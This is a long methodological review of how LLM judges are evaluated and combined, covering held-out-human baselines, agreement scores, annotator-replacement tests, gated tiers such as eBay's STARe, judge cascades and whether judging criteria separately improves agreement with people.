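Agreement among people is often called the human ceiling. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) shows why it is needed. Annotators chose which of two systems a user would find more satisfying, or called them about the same. Two LLM judges had an average kappa of only 0.34 with the annotators, but the annotators' kappa with one another was 0.19. Ties account for much of the remaining disagreement, since the judges called them on 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs and the annotators in 22% of their ratings.

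Comparing these judges' agreement with people to people's agreement with each other can misleadingly suggest that the judges are better than people, most clearly when researchers combine several human ratings into one. Suppose any two people's satisfaction ratings correlate at 0.5. The average of six people's ratings contains much less noise than one person's, so a seventh person's ratings would correlate with that average at about 0.65. A judge exactly as good as the seventh person would also get about 0.65, and would seem to beat the human "ceiling" of 0.5.

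He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, correct for this with a held-out-human baseline. They set aside one rater, take the median of the others' scores for each item, and compare the absent rater's scores with those medians. They do this for every rater in turn and put all the pairs into one calculation of Krippendorff's alpha:

baseline = α(each rater's score, median of the other raters)

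judge's agreement = α(judge's score, median of all raters)

gap = baseline − judge's agreement

A positive gap means a person agrees with the group more closely than the judge does. Both are measured the same way, except that the judge's median includes one extra rater.

The same reasoning applies to the ratings collected by Deng and colleagues. Assuming all raters are equally reliable, the reliability of the three-person averages implies that a fourth person would correlate with the average at an estimated 0.58 for empathy and 0.53 for respectful tone. GPT-4o reached 0.65 and 0.54, so it did about as well as another person. For specificity and ethical guidance, a fourth person would reach about 0.57 and 0.54, but GPT-4o reached only 0.38 and 0.34. Disagreement among the human raters therefore can't explain GPT-4o's low agreement with them on those two dimensions.

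### Results on three software benchmarks

He et al. tested their method on software engineering rather than conversation, but several of their criteria resemble those of a user-experience judge. Three people rated each of 1,163 code summaries for content, conciseness and fluency. Six people rated 400 commit messages, programmers' notes explaining a change, for how well they described what had changed and why. Nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code.

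The team first re-examined the best judge from each original study. These are five of the nine comparisons, all in Krippendorff's alpha:

| Criterion | Judge | People with one another | Judge with the median | Held-out person with the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary content, Java | GPT-4-turbo | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Summary content, Python | GPT-4-turbo | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Commit message, what changed | GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
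| Commit message, why | GPT-4 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Code readability | Mistral Large | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The judge did worse than the held-out person in all nine comparisons, although the difference on readability could be due to chance. On the last two criteria, the judge appears to beat people only when it isn't compared with the held-out person.

A second illusion arises when researchers look only at items on which people disagree, because a model can then seem better than the human raters. These items were selected because those particular raters gave scattered scores, so their agreement is bound to look poor. A new rater, human or model, had no part in the selection and will often score nearer the middle. On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.41 to 0.45, while the held-out-human baseline was about 0. He and colleagues then had a human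 rater act as the judge and used only the other two raters to select the disputed items. The human judge led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, more than GPT-4-turbo's 0.26 and 0.30 on the same items. The model's apparent superiority on disputed items is therefore weak evidence of its ability.

Newer and more elaborate judges were not consistently better than the original. The team tried Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, along with two multi-agent methods. In CodeVisionary, several agents write separate assessments and then negotiate a score. SE-Jury combines the verdicts of several judging strategies. Each of the five agreed with the human median better than the original judge did in at most four of the nine comparisons. On the reasons given in commit messages, for instance, the three frontier models scored 0.60 to 0.64, below GPT-4's 0.75.

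Readability was an exception, with CodeVisionary reaching 0.52 and SE-Jury 0.46, compared with 0.40 for a held-out person and less than 0.20 for each frontier model. CodeVisionary also matched people on the conciseness of summaries, where SE-Jury's agreement was negative. Both multi-agent methods ran on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini to save money, so the study doesn't show how they would perform with a frontier model. The frontier models also used prompts written for older judges, which may have worsened their results.

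### One score that allows for disagreement

Comparing judges separately on clear and disputed items produces a lot of numbers. He and colleagues therefore also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), which is 0 for random scoring and 1 for agreement as close as that between people. It uses three average distances for each item i:

- Hᵢ, between pairs of human scores
- Jᵢ, between the judge's score and the human scores
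- Rᵢ, between the human scores and those of a random scorer who uses each score as often as people do overall

Each item gets a weight, wᵢ = max(0, Rᵢ − Hᵢ), so items count more when people agree much better than chance. Then

HCA = Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Jᵢ) / Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Hᵢ)

The paper works through an example with three items on a five-point scale, where all five scores are equally common overall:

| Human scores | Hᵢ | Rᵢ | Weight | Judge's score | Jᵢ |
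|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | Any | Not needed |

The judge's HCA is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67), or 0.60. This puts the judge 60% of the way from random scoring to human agreement.

On commit messages, GPT-4 scored 0.75 for what had changed and 0.87 for why, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.79 and 0.76. All three frontier models had negative scores on the conciseness of Java summaries, so a random scorer would have been closer to people's ratings. Many judges scored near or above 1 on readability, but those scores mean little because people barely agreed with each other more than they would by chance.

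The weighting has a drawback for user experience because it excludes a reply that three customers rate 1, 3 and 5, even though a shop might very much want to know that the reply divides people. HCA is therefore better suited to choosing a judge than to deciding which conversations deserve attention.

### The alternative annotator test

A shop may only want to know whether it can replace its annotators with a judge. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a procedure that gives a yes or no answer:

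1. At least three people and the judge rate the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and, for each item, measures how close that person and the judge each come to the remaining people's ratings.
3. The judge gets a point if it is at least as close as the person, and the person gets a point if he or she is at least as close as the judge. A tie gives both a point.
4. A statistical test checks whether the judge's share of points is greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the savings from using a judge, and the recommended value is 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers.
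5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge is closer than one annotator on 20 of 100 replies, the annotator is closer on 25, and they tie on 55. A tie counts for both, so the judge scores 75% and the annotator 80%. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge passes (p ≈ 0.01). With 0.1 it doesn't (p ≈ 0.23), because 100 replies are too few to rule out that it is more than 10 points worse. The result can therefore depend on the allowance, which reflects how expensive the shop considers its annotators, so the shop should set it before looking at the results.

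Calderon and colleagues also average the judge's share of points over all the annotators. This average is the probability that the judge is as good as or better than a randomly chosen annotator, which is useful for comparing judges.

Six models and four prompting techniques were tested on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one combination passed. That is encouraging, but a team that tries many combinations and keeps one that passes should retest it on new items. Adding examples to the prompt generally helped, while asking for step-by-step reasoning or combining several outputs did not bring similar benefits.

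The phone framework's data has only two annotators per sample, so it wouldn't qualify for this test. *AltRA-Test* (2026) relaxes one requirement by letting different people annotate different items. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the group gets meaningfully worse. About 100 items are often enough. Models passed in about half of the real-world setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

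Both tests need several ratings of each item, but a conversation usually has only one user. If the shop's annotators are outsiders, passing shows that the judge can stand in for an outsider, who may not know that the customer bought her shoes 40 days ago. The shop could instead ask customers to rate their own conversations, and have both the judge and an outside annotator predict those ratings. If both predict badly, replacing the annotator with the judge won't tell the shop much about its customers, so the shop would do better to keep asking them.

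## Ordering the tiers and combining their verdicts

With separate tiers, the shop gets several verdicts on each reply. Assistant A fails on correctness and does well on experience, while assistant B does the opposite. To choose between them, the shop has to turn the verdicts into one label or score. It can average them, let one tier overrule the others, or pass all the reports to a final judge.

### Weighted averages

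The simplest arrangement runs the tiers in parallel and averages their scores with a formula. *ToolTurns* does this with five scores, giving correctness a weight of 0.30. A conversation that ends in a wrong answer but is otherwise perfect therefore scores 0.70. A conversation that is correct and consistent but gets only 0.5 for relevance, efficiency and adaptability scores 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.75. If those three scores drop to 0.25, the total falls to 0.625, so a friendly assistant that gives the wrong return period could score higher than a curt one that gives the right period.

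Giving correctness a higher weight would help. But if correctness is scored as all or nothing, it needs more than half of the total weight to ensure that a correct conversation always outscores a wrong one, and the other criteria then count for little.

A criterion's influence on a ranking also depends on how much its scores vary. Across the nine assistants in *ToolTurns*, average correctness ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 and average efficiency from 0.43 to 0.70. After weighting, efficiency can make two assistants' totals differ by up to 0.053 and correctness by up to 0.047, even though correctness has the larger weight.

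The weighted totals were a poor guide to whether the assistants solved users' problems. A separate judge assessed whether each assistant had fully met each request, and the ranking by success had a Spearman correlation of only 0.23 with the ranking by total. GPT-5.4 mini came first on the total and second to last on success, while GLM-5.2 came seventh on the total and second on success. Based on the published averages, the correctness scores alone have a correlation of 0.60 with success. With only nine assistants, these correlations are imprecise, but averaging in the other four criteria seems to have made the score less informative about success. The success judge also agreed better with people (kappa 0.68) than the judge of the five criteria did (weighted kappa 0.53).

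Adjusting the weights may not be worth much effort. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and their individual verdicts fixed and changed only the method of combining the verdicts. Neither weighting the criteria differently nor arranging them in a hierarchy improved results consistently, which suggests that the choice of criteria matters more.

### Gates and caps

When a tier acts as a gate, a reply that fails it is rejected regardless of its other qualities. If the shop puts its correctness check first, A's reply is labeled "bad" because it promised 60 days and the policy allows 30, and its evaluation stops there. B's reply passes and moves on to the experience tier, which might lower it from "excellent" to "acceptable" for curtness, but B still wins no matter how friendly A was.

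There is also a milder option. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding assistants, combines weighted criteria with "blockers", which cap the total score if an essential criterion fails, and with gates that no other score can offset. With the *ToolTurns* weights, the three rules would give these results:

| Conversation | Weighted average | Average with a cap of 0.60 for wrong answers | Average after a gate |
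|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, otherwise perfect | 0.70 | 0.60 | Fail |
| Correct and consistent, 0.5 on the rest | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Correct and consistent, 0.25 on the rest | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The cap puts the wrong conversation last here, but it could still beat a correct one that does very badly on everything else.

Gates hide progress among weak systems. Four of the models in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of runs, so a pass/fail score would barely distinguish them. A developer still improving a poor assistant may learn more from partial credit, and can add the gate when deciding whether to release the assistant.

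Gates work best for failures that a check can establish with near certainty. The gate in *ToolTurns* is an ordinary program that runs before the success judge and fails a request if the tools returned only placeholder documentation instead of data. This happened on 20 of 70,740 requests, so the gate hardly affected the results, but it took almost no compute to run.

### A final judge that reads the reports

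A final judge can handle cases that a formula's designer did not foresee. Suppose the correctness tier rejects A's 60-day return period, but the consistency tier's report shows that another assistant cited a holiday promotion with a longer return period. An average would leave out that detail, and a gate would already have rejected the reply. A final judge could flag the conflict for another check. The recommendation system RecGPT-V2 has a "senior reviewer" in a similar role. Debate is another way to settle conflicts between judges.

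But a final judge can bring back the problem the tiers were meant to solve. If it reads "incorrect return period" next to "highly satisfied, warm and natural", it may give A a 6 out of 10, and a different score on the next run. You et al. note that fixed formulas make the combination reproducible. A final judge that sees only the other judges' summaries also cannot discover that one of them read the policy for coats instead of shoes.

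The shop could use a gate to settle clear factual errors and call the final judge only when the remaining reports conflict. One system in the survey by You and colleagues uses a related rule, taking a majority vote and settling persistent conflicts by the severity of the labels.

### How eBay combines its tiers

*Structured & Tiered Agentic Response Evaluation (STARe)* (Singh, Bhadouria and colleagues, 2026) describes a tiered judge for eBay's shopping assistant. It replaced a single judge that rated from 1 to 5 how well a reply resolved the user's request. The earlier judge often gave low scores to friendly answers to "hey there!" because they completed no task, and it sometimes favoured long or polished replies over well-grounded ones.

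STARe first runs yes/no checks for critical failures. The checks cover lost context, misunderstood messages (including unjustified refusals), violations of policy or safety rules, and invented claims. A single failure makes the final label "Bad".

If the reply passes, a routing model assigns the user's message to one of roughly 20 intents, such as comparing products, checking compatibility or making small talk. Each intent has a list of things the reply should contain and a list of things it must avoid. For example, if a user asks whether a game works on a PS5, the reply should cover compatibility rules and must not guess. A content judge marks which expectations the reply meets and which violations it contains, then rates it "Excellent", "Acceptable" or "Bad".

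Only "Excellent" replies reach the last layer, which checks for four lesser faults: covering only part of the request, the wrong tone for eBay, poor structure, and irrelevant next steps. Any of them lowers the label to "Acceptable", but they can't make it "Bad".

The paper writes the critical checks as a product:

g = (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂) × … × (1 − m_K)

Each m is 1 if that failure is present and 0 if it is absent, so a single failure makes g equal to 0. The penalties have a product of the same form. The final label then follows from five cases:

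| Critical checks | Content rating | Penalties | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one failure | Not needed | Not needed | Bad |
| No failures | Bad | Not needed | Bad |
| No failures | Acceptable | Not needed | Acceptable |
| No failures | Excellent | At least one | Acceptable |
| No failures | Excellent | None | Excellent |

The customer's question about her shoes would fall under eBay's intent for orders, returns and disputes. Replies under that intent should show empathy and give support after the purchase, and they must not blame the user, invent internal details, guarantee outcomes or push further sales. B's "30 days" shows no empathy, so the content judge would probably rate it "Acceptable". This is a guess, because the paper doesn't say how met expectations and violations determine the rating.

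A's reply should get a "Bad" for its invented return period. But the paper's formal definition gives the judge only the user's message, the earlier conversation and the reply. The policy check's prompt may include eBay's rules, although the paper doesn't specify this. Without the relevant rule, A's reply could get an "Excellent" despite the gate.

If the penalty layer checks tone only in replies rated "Excellent", the shop also can't use those results to learn how often its assistant is rude overall. It would need to run the check on a random sample of all replies.

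### STARe's agreement with experts

Singh, Bhadouria and colleagues tested the judge on 500 replies, with rare failures deliberately overrepresented. Four experts labelled the replies. The paper reports Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, for the experts alone and for "HJ+LLM", the human judges plus the model.

The paper's text cites kappas of 0.93 for understanding context, 0.83 for understanding the user's message and 0.93 for routing as evidence that the model agrees with people. In the table, however, these figures measure the experts' agreement with one another.

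The second column probably pools all five raters, which makes the model look better than it is. Five raters form ten pairs, and six of those pairs contain only experts. If kappa is roughly an average over pairs, then

pooled kappa ≈ 0.6 × kappa among experts + 0.4 × kappa between model and experts

For policy and safety compliance, the experts' kappa is 0.96 and the pooled kappa is 0.86. The model's own agreement with the experts would then be (0.86 − 0.6 × 0.96) / 0.4 = 0.71. The last column below applies the same calculation to every check:

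| Check | Among experts | Experts and model | Implied, model with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context understanding | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| User message understanding | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Policy and safety compliance | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Invented claims | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Routing by intent | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Content | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Request only partly covered | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
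| Tone and voice | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Structure and clarity | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Relevance of next steps | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Rounding could shift the implied figures by about 0.02, and the approximation works best when the model and the experts use each label about equally often.

On content, the model agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with one another, so better rubrics may help more than a better model. On structure and clarity, the experts almost always agree with one another, but the model often differs from them. These errors have limited effect in STARe because a mistaken penalty can only move a reply from "Excellent" to "Acceptable". The weaker result on policy matters more because a mistake there can make a reply "Bad".

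Singh, Bhadouria and colleagues also report that the new framework improves "inter-rater agreement" by more than 30% over the old single judge, but they give no table, sample size or measure for this comparison. It isn't clear whether the raters include the model, or how much of the gain comes from replacing a five-point scale with coarser labels, so the claim is weak evidence that the tiers themselves help.

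The evidence that STARe helps with diagnosis is a little better. Conversations with negative user feedback had 1.63 times as many detected errors as those with positive feedback, though this comparison covers only users who left feedback. The team also traced about 15% of bad replies and half of the policy violations to routing failures, apparently in the assistant itself.

### How errors add up

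Each additional gate can reject more good replies. Suppose four gates each reject 5% of good replies, and their errors are independent. A good reply passes all four with probability 0.95⁴ = 0.815, so together they reject 18.5% of good replies. To keep the total at 5%, each gate would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.3%. If the four 5% gates all rejected the same good replies, the total would be 5%, so the actual rate depends on how correlated their errors are.

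STARe has four critical checks and four penalties. If each had a 5% false-alarm rate, 18.5% of truly excellent replies would be rated "Bad" and another 15% would drop to "Acceptable", even if the router and the content judge made no mistakes. The paper doesn't report the actual false-alarm rates.

False alarms are a bigger problem when real failures are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies contain a false promise, and a gate catches 18 of them but also rejects 5% of the other 980. It rejects 67 replies, and 49 of them are fine. STARe's test sample contained extra failures, which makes sense for measuring how well the judge detects them, but the judge's rejections would be less reliable in ordinary traffic.

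*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) makes a similar calculation for judging stages that run in sequence. If three stages are each 85% accurate, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.85³ = 0.39. The review therefore advises at most three stages in healthcare unless the developers can justify more. The calculation treats any mistake as a failure of the whole system, which is too pessimistic if a later stage can correct an earlier one.

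Often it can't. Suppose the customer asks "How long do I have with these shoes?" and STARe's router classifies this as a question about shoe care. The content judge then checks for cleaning or storage advice and marks B's correct "30 days" as "Bad". The judge has followed its instructions correctly, but they were for a different question. The implied kappa of 0.73 for routing suggests such mistakes are not rare.

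*ToolTurns* has a similar weakness. It splits each conversation into three requests, and its success judge receives only the tool results from the current request. An assistant that correctly reuses an order date from the first request may therefore seem to have invented it in the second. All nine assistants did worse on the second follow-up than on the first request, by 2 to 16 percentage points. The benchmark's developers can't tell how much of the drop comes from this missing evidence.

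An evaluator can reduce this lock-in by giving every tier the original conversation and evidence, not just the previous tier's label. It can also send a random sample of rejected replies through the remaining tiers, or to a person, to estimate how often the gates are wrong.

When no tier uses another's output, changing the order of strict gates doesn't change the final label. It does affect the amount of compute used, but stopping early reduces this only modestly. If 10% of replies fail the first tier and half of the rest reach the third, 1,000 replies require 2,350 tier evaluations instead of 3,000, a reduction of 22%. It makes sense to start with checks that use little compute and that replies often fail.

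Running judges one after another also takes longer. *Taming Scylla* (Villmow, 2026) tested seven set-ups of a coding tool by having each write a program that prints "Hello, World!". Three judges ran in sequence and took 128 to 178 seconds per set-up, or 77% to 86% of the total time. None of them needed another's verdict, so running them in parallel would have cut the wait to the time the slowest judge took. Each set-up was tried only once, but a shop that checks replies before customers see them would also wait longer if its judges ran in sequence.

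### From single replies to whole conversations

Tiers can also differ in how much of the conversation they judge. If the customer asks how long she has and then says "Please start the return", B might answer "30 days" and then give general instructions instead of starting it. Each reply may look reasonable alone, but the customer hasn't achieved her goal. TD-Eval addresses part of this problem by scoring single turns and comparing whole dialogues.

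*How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026) describes three layers of tests run on a company's assistant before each release. In the first, a judge scores single replies to a fixed set of questions, and ordinary code compares numbers in the replies with the database. In the second, a language model asks follow-up questions that change the subject or go into more detail. The third simulates users with a goal, a personality and limited patience, and a judge decides whether they achieved the goal.

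The framework turns a layer's results into one of three decisions:

- PROMOTE, if the layer meets all its thresholds
- HOLD, if it misses a threshold but at least 60% of its tests pass
- ROLLBACK, if fewer than 60% pass

The layers judge whole versions of an assistant rather than single replies. A ROLLBACK from any layer blocks the release, and it goes ahead automatically only if every layer returns PROMOTE. Any other combination of verdicts goes to a person. So far, only the first layer acts as an automatic gate, and people read the reports from the other two. The second layer has no thresholds of its own.

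The choice of layer made a large difference to the verdicts. In 83 runs, the first layer returned 29 HOLDs and no ROLLBACKs. In 21 runs, the simulated users produced 1 PROMOTE, 13 HOLDs and 7 ROLLBACKs. With thresholds this close to an assistant's real performance, the decision depends partly on luck. The simulated users' one PROMOTE came from a run with a 70% pass rate, which only just met the threshold and had a 95% interval of 60% to 77%.

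Maiorano argues that the layers complement one another because their quality scores hardly correlate, with Spearman correlations between −0.15 and 0.14 in one synchronised run. But the layers used different questions and conversations, and Maiorano doesn't explain how the scores were paired. Arbitrary pairs would give correlations near zero even if the layers measured the same thing. The individual failures are more convincing evidence, since in 4 of the 15 follow-up conversations the assistant began with an acceptable reply and then lost the context completely.

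A run with 108 simulated users takes about 12 minutes and costs $0.17, which covers the simulation and the judging but apparently not the assistant's own model calls. Maiorano estimates that two human evaluators would cost $1,080. They might also reach different verdicts from the third layer's judge, which nobody has yet compared with human ratings. The first layer's judge agreed with two people at kappas of 0.44 and 0.15, while the two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.36.

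### Cheap judges first

An evaluator can also order judges by price, so that a cheap judge handles the easy cases and passes the uncertain ones to a stronger judge. This is called a cascade. The judges in a cascade all answer the same question, and a cascade can be used inside any of the three tiers.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested a cascade that starts with JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no explanation. If the highest probability is above a threshold, the cascade accepts the verdict. Otherwise it asks GPT-6 Astra. The team measured these fees and typical response times:

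| Judge | Fee per 1,000 judgments | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | $0.04 | 0.15 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.39 | 0.55 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra | $12.18 | 1.89 seconds |

The cascade sent 31% of 1,610 answer pairs to GPT-6. It was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. The cost fell less than the number of calls, probably because the difficult pairs required more reasoning. On two new sets of harder questions about correctness, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy but sent it 74% of the pairs, so it saved only about a quarter of the fee.

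The savings depend on how reliably the cheap judge flags verdicts that may be wrong. JEV did this less reliably when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, and when it judged open-ended prose without a reference. On that kind of prose, all the LLM judges were close to chance but still confident. A's warm but mistaken promise could therefore be the kind of reply that a cheap judge accepts without escalating it.

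Rao and Callison-Burch found a further limit when they used JEV on rubrics, including rubrics for dialogue. When JEV was confidently wrong, the more expensive judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, cascades that started with JEV were at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. They still saved a lot of money, since the other judges cost at least 16 times as much as JEV. Both these results and those of Li and colleagues suggest that the main benefit is lower cost.

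A cascade saves nothing if the first judge is too weak. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a cascade whose first judge had near-chance accuracy and passed 92% to 100% of cases to the second. It recommends against a cascade when the first judge is less than 60% accurate, and advises measuring how often the two judges make the same errors before building one.

The shop also needs to set the threshold on its own conversations. Li and colleagues found that with about 100 labelled examples, choosing the threshold that looked best carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy reduced the risk to about 5%. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) sets a target for agreement with people and lets each judge abstain when it can't meet that target. In its three-model cascades for judging summaries,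 the strongest model handled fewer than 30% of cases. The target covers only the verdicts the cascade accepts, so someone still has to judge the cases on which every model abstains.

### Selective re-evaluation and the daily bill

The pipeline at Lowe's uses a different kind of second attempt, which Kumar M and colleagues call selective re-evaluation. A program looks for records with missing scores, values outside the permitted range or output that it can't parse. It reruns only those records, up to three times, and merges the new results into the old dataset. This avoids repeating a whole day's work because of a few faulty outputs. But it checks only the form of a verdict, so it would accept a wrong score in a valid format, such as a 5 for the truthfulness of A's promise.

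Kumar M and colleagues suggest using small models for daily monitoring and large ones for risky, uncertain or randomly selected conversations. They didn't test this arrangement, but they found that a small model was worse than a large one at classifying conversations by intent and product area. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.93 for one with 70 billion.

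At the fees Li and colleagues measured, one judgment for each of the 50,000 records that Lowe's handles daily would cost about $2 a day with JEV, $609 with GPT-6 and $250 with the cascade. Longer conversations would cost more, and judging five criteria separately could cost up to five times as much. Looking up evidence to check just one criterion in every record would cost $6,000 a day at SAURON's 12 cents per criterion. A retailer of this size would probably run the full evidence check only on a random sample and on replies that make a promise about money, dates or returns.

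## Does judging criteria separately improve agreement?

Judging accuracy, tone and other criteria separately costs more than asking for one verdict, so the shop needs to know whether separate verdicts agree more closely with people's judgments. The one published comparison that isolates the effect of separate calls in judging dialogue found almost no difference. Most other comparisons change several things at once, though there are good reasons to expect separate verdicts to agree more closely.

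### Halo effects and confused criteria

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920, after noticing that army officers' ratings of their men on separate qualities, such as intelligence and physique, correlated more closely than seemed plausible. LLM judges can show a related effect. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), Stureborg and colleagues found that when a model scores several attributes in a single output, the earlier scores influence the later ones. A judge that has just given assistant A a 5 for tone may therefore be more likely to give it a 5 for accuracy.

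A judge can also confuse one criterion with another. Hu, Gao and colleagues, in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), edited texts to damage one quality at a time and found that LLM judges often lowered their scores for other qualities too. For example, a judge might mark B's "30 days" down for fluency because it is curt. Sometimes the rubric causes the confusion, as when the prompt for the student chatbot competition gave "skill" and "talent" the same definition. Judging the two in separate calls can't fix this, because both calls would contain the same definition.

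Separate calls also remove only part of the halo effect. The input to a call that scores only accuracy leaves out the tone score but still includes A's warm reply. To remove the warmth, an evaluator could extract the claim "the customer has 60 days" and send only that to the judge, as some of the correctness checkers do.

Removing the halo effect could lower a judge's agreement with people, because people's ratings may contain it too. In HelpSteer2, a public set of rated assistant replies, human scores for correctness and overall helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94. Correct replies are usually more helpful, so this doesn't prove a halo effect. But if the raters let their general impression affect their correctness scores, a judge that scored only correctness would agree with them less.

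Researchers began judging criteria separately soon after LLM judges became common. In Branch-Solve-Merge (2023), a model lists criteria that suit the question, judges the answers on each criterion separately, and then merges the results. HD-Eval (2024) goes further by having a language model help break broad criteria into finer ones.

On news summaries, *HD-Eval*'s Spearman correlation with the average human rating was 0.60 for relevance and 0.46 for consistency with the article. Agreement among three experts suggests that another expert would reach about 0.61 for relevance and 0.85 for consistency. The judge was therefore about as good as an expert on relevance but much worse at noticing factual errors, so finer criteria don't necessarily help a judge check facts.

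Agreement also depends heavily on which humans provide the ratings. The correlation between crowd workers' and experts' ratings of the same summaries ranged from −0.03 to 0.09, so no judge could have agreed well with both groups.

### Three changes that studies often mix

Suppose the shop replaces a single 1-to-10 score with separate judges for accuracy and tone, and agreement with people improves. There are at least three possible reasons:

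- The rubric is better, because someone has written down that a wrong return period is a serious error.
- Each criterion has a separate call, so one score can't influence another.
- Each criterion has a specialised agent, which may have its own instructions, training or access to the returns policy.

The shop could get the first benefit by adding a sentence to its existing prompt. The second requires more calls, and the third may require a new system. The shop can't learn which one it needs from a comparison that changes all three.

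### Adding criteria within one call

In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of using criteria without adding calls at T-Tech, a Russian company where one language model serves more than 200 internal applications. Their judge, DeepSeek-V3-0324, compares two outputs for the same request. With a single prompt for all types of task, its agreement with experts reached a kappa of only 0.62, so the team tried different methods for different tasks.

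For summaries and other written content, another model generated a checklist for each request. The checklist contained objective criteria, based on the fixed part of the request, and subjective ones, based on the details of the particular case. The team then compared four methods, with each result averaged over three runs and each pair judged in both orders:

| Method | Kappa on summarisation | Kappa on content generation |
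|---|---|---|
| One verdict, no checklist | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| One verdict, with the checklist as guidance | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| A grade for each criterion, combined by a fixed rule | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| A grade for each criterion, then an overall verdict | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Adding the checklist raised kappa by 0.07 and 0.06. The judge still gave a single verdict, so this gain came from a better rubric. Also asking for a grade on every criterion raised kappa by a further 0.24 on content generation but lowered it by 0.10 on summarisation. All four methods put every criterion in the same call, so none of these differences come from using separate calls.

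The fixed rule rejects an output that fails any objective criterion and uses the subjective criteria only if neither output has failed. The rule seems reasonable, because when the team applied it to the annotators' grades for each criterion, it reproduced their overall verdicts with a kappa of 0.85 on summarisation and 0.87 on content generation. The judge's lower agreement probably comes from errors in its individual grades, since one mistaken "fail" on an objective criterion can decide the comparison. But the annotators gave both the grades and the overall verdicts, so a halo effect could have made the two fit more closely.

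The subjective criteria mattered most for content generation. Without them, the annotators' grades on the other criteria agreed with their overall verdicts with a kappa of only 0.49. A shop that checked only whether a reply stated the return period and gave the right link would miss much of why people prefer one reply to another.

In another change, the team gave the judge human-checked reference answers for classification and information extraction, and kappa rose from 0.63 to 0.88. The two figures measure slightly different things, because the first judge picked the better output and the second checked correctness. Still, a company with good reference answers would probably gain a lot by using them for tasks like these.

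More detailed criteria can also make agreement worse. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, tested this by adding parts to the judge's instructions one at a time. Experts gave each of 45 reports two ratings, and the researchers averaged the results of five LLM judges. The judges' scores correlated fairly well with the experts' when the instructions asked for overall quality or listed a few broad dimensions. The correlation fell when the researchers divided the dimensions into many fine-grained items, then rose to its highest level when they added expert guidance on what to look for in each task.

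A plausible explanation is that fine-grained items need knowledge that the judge lacks. "Does the reply handle exceptions correctly?" is more specific than "Is the reply accurate?", but it helps little if the judge doesn't know that the shop excludes worn shoes. Telling the judge about that exclusion might help more than adding ten criteria.

*Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) tests a judge that grades search results separately on exactness, coverage, topicality and fit with the context, then combines the grades into a relevance label. Across three datasets and three language models, this method consistently did better than several established ones. It also ranked search systems almost exactly as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99, though ranking whole systems is much easier than judging single results. The paper attributes the improvement to criteria that complement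 one another. Topicality was essential but not enough, which suggests that the choice of criteria helped. Because the method changed the criteria and the scoring together, it is unclear whether grading the criteria separately also helped.

### The same criteria in separate calls

To isolate the effect of separate calls, an evaluator must keep the wording of the criteria fixed. Rao and Callison-Burch did this with three relatively cheap judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each judge gave about 5,000 verdicts on nine datasets, first with one criterion per call and then with the whole rubric in one call, which still returned a verdict for each criterion.

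Nine datasets and three judges give 27 comparisons. The single call was more accurate in 13, less accurate in 11 and equally accurate in 3. Four differences were statistically significant before correction for the number of comparisons, two in each direction. After correction, only two remained significant. Both favoured the single call and came from a set of essays by English learners, where judging the whole rubric at once raised Luna's accuracy by 5.9 percentage points and Gemini's by 6.1.

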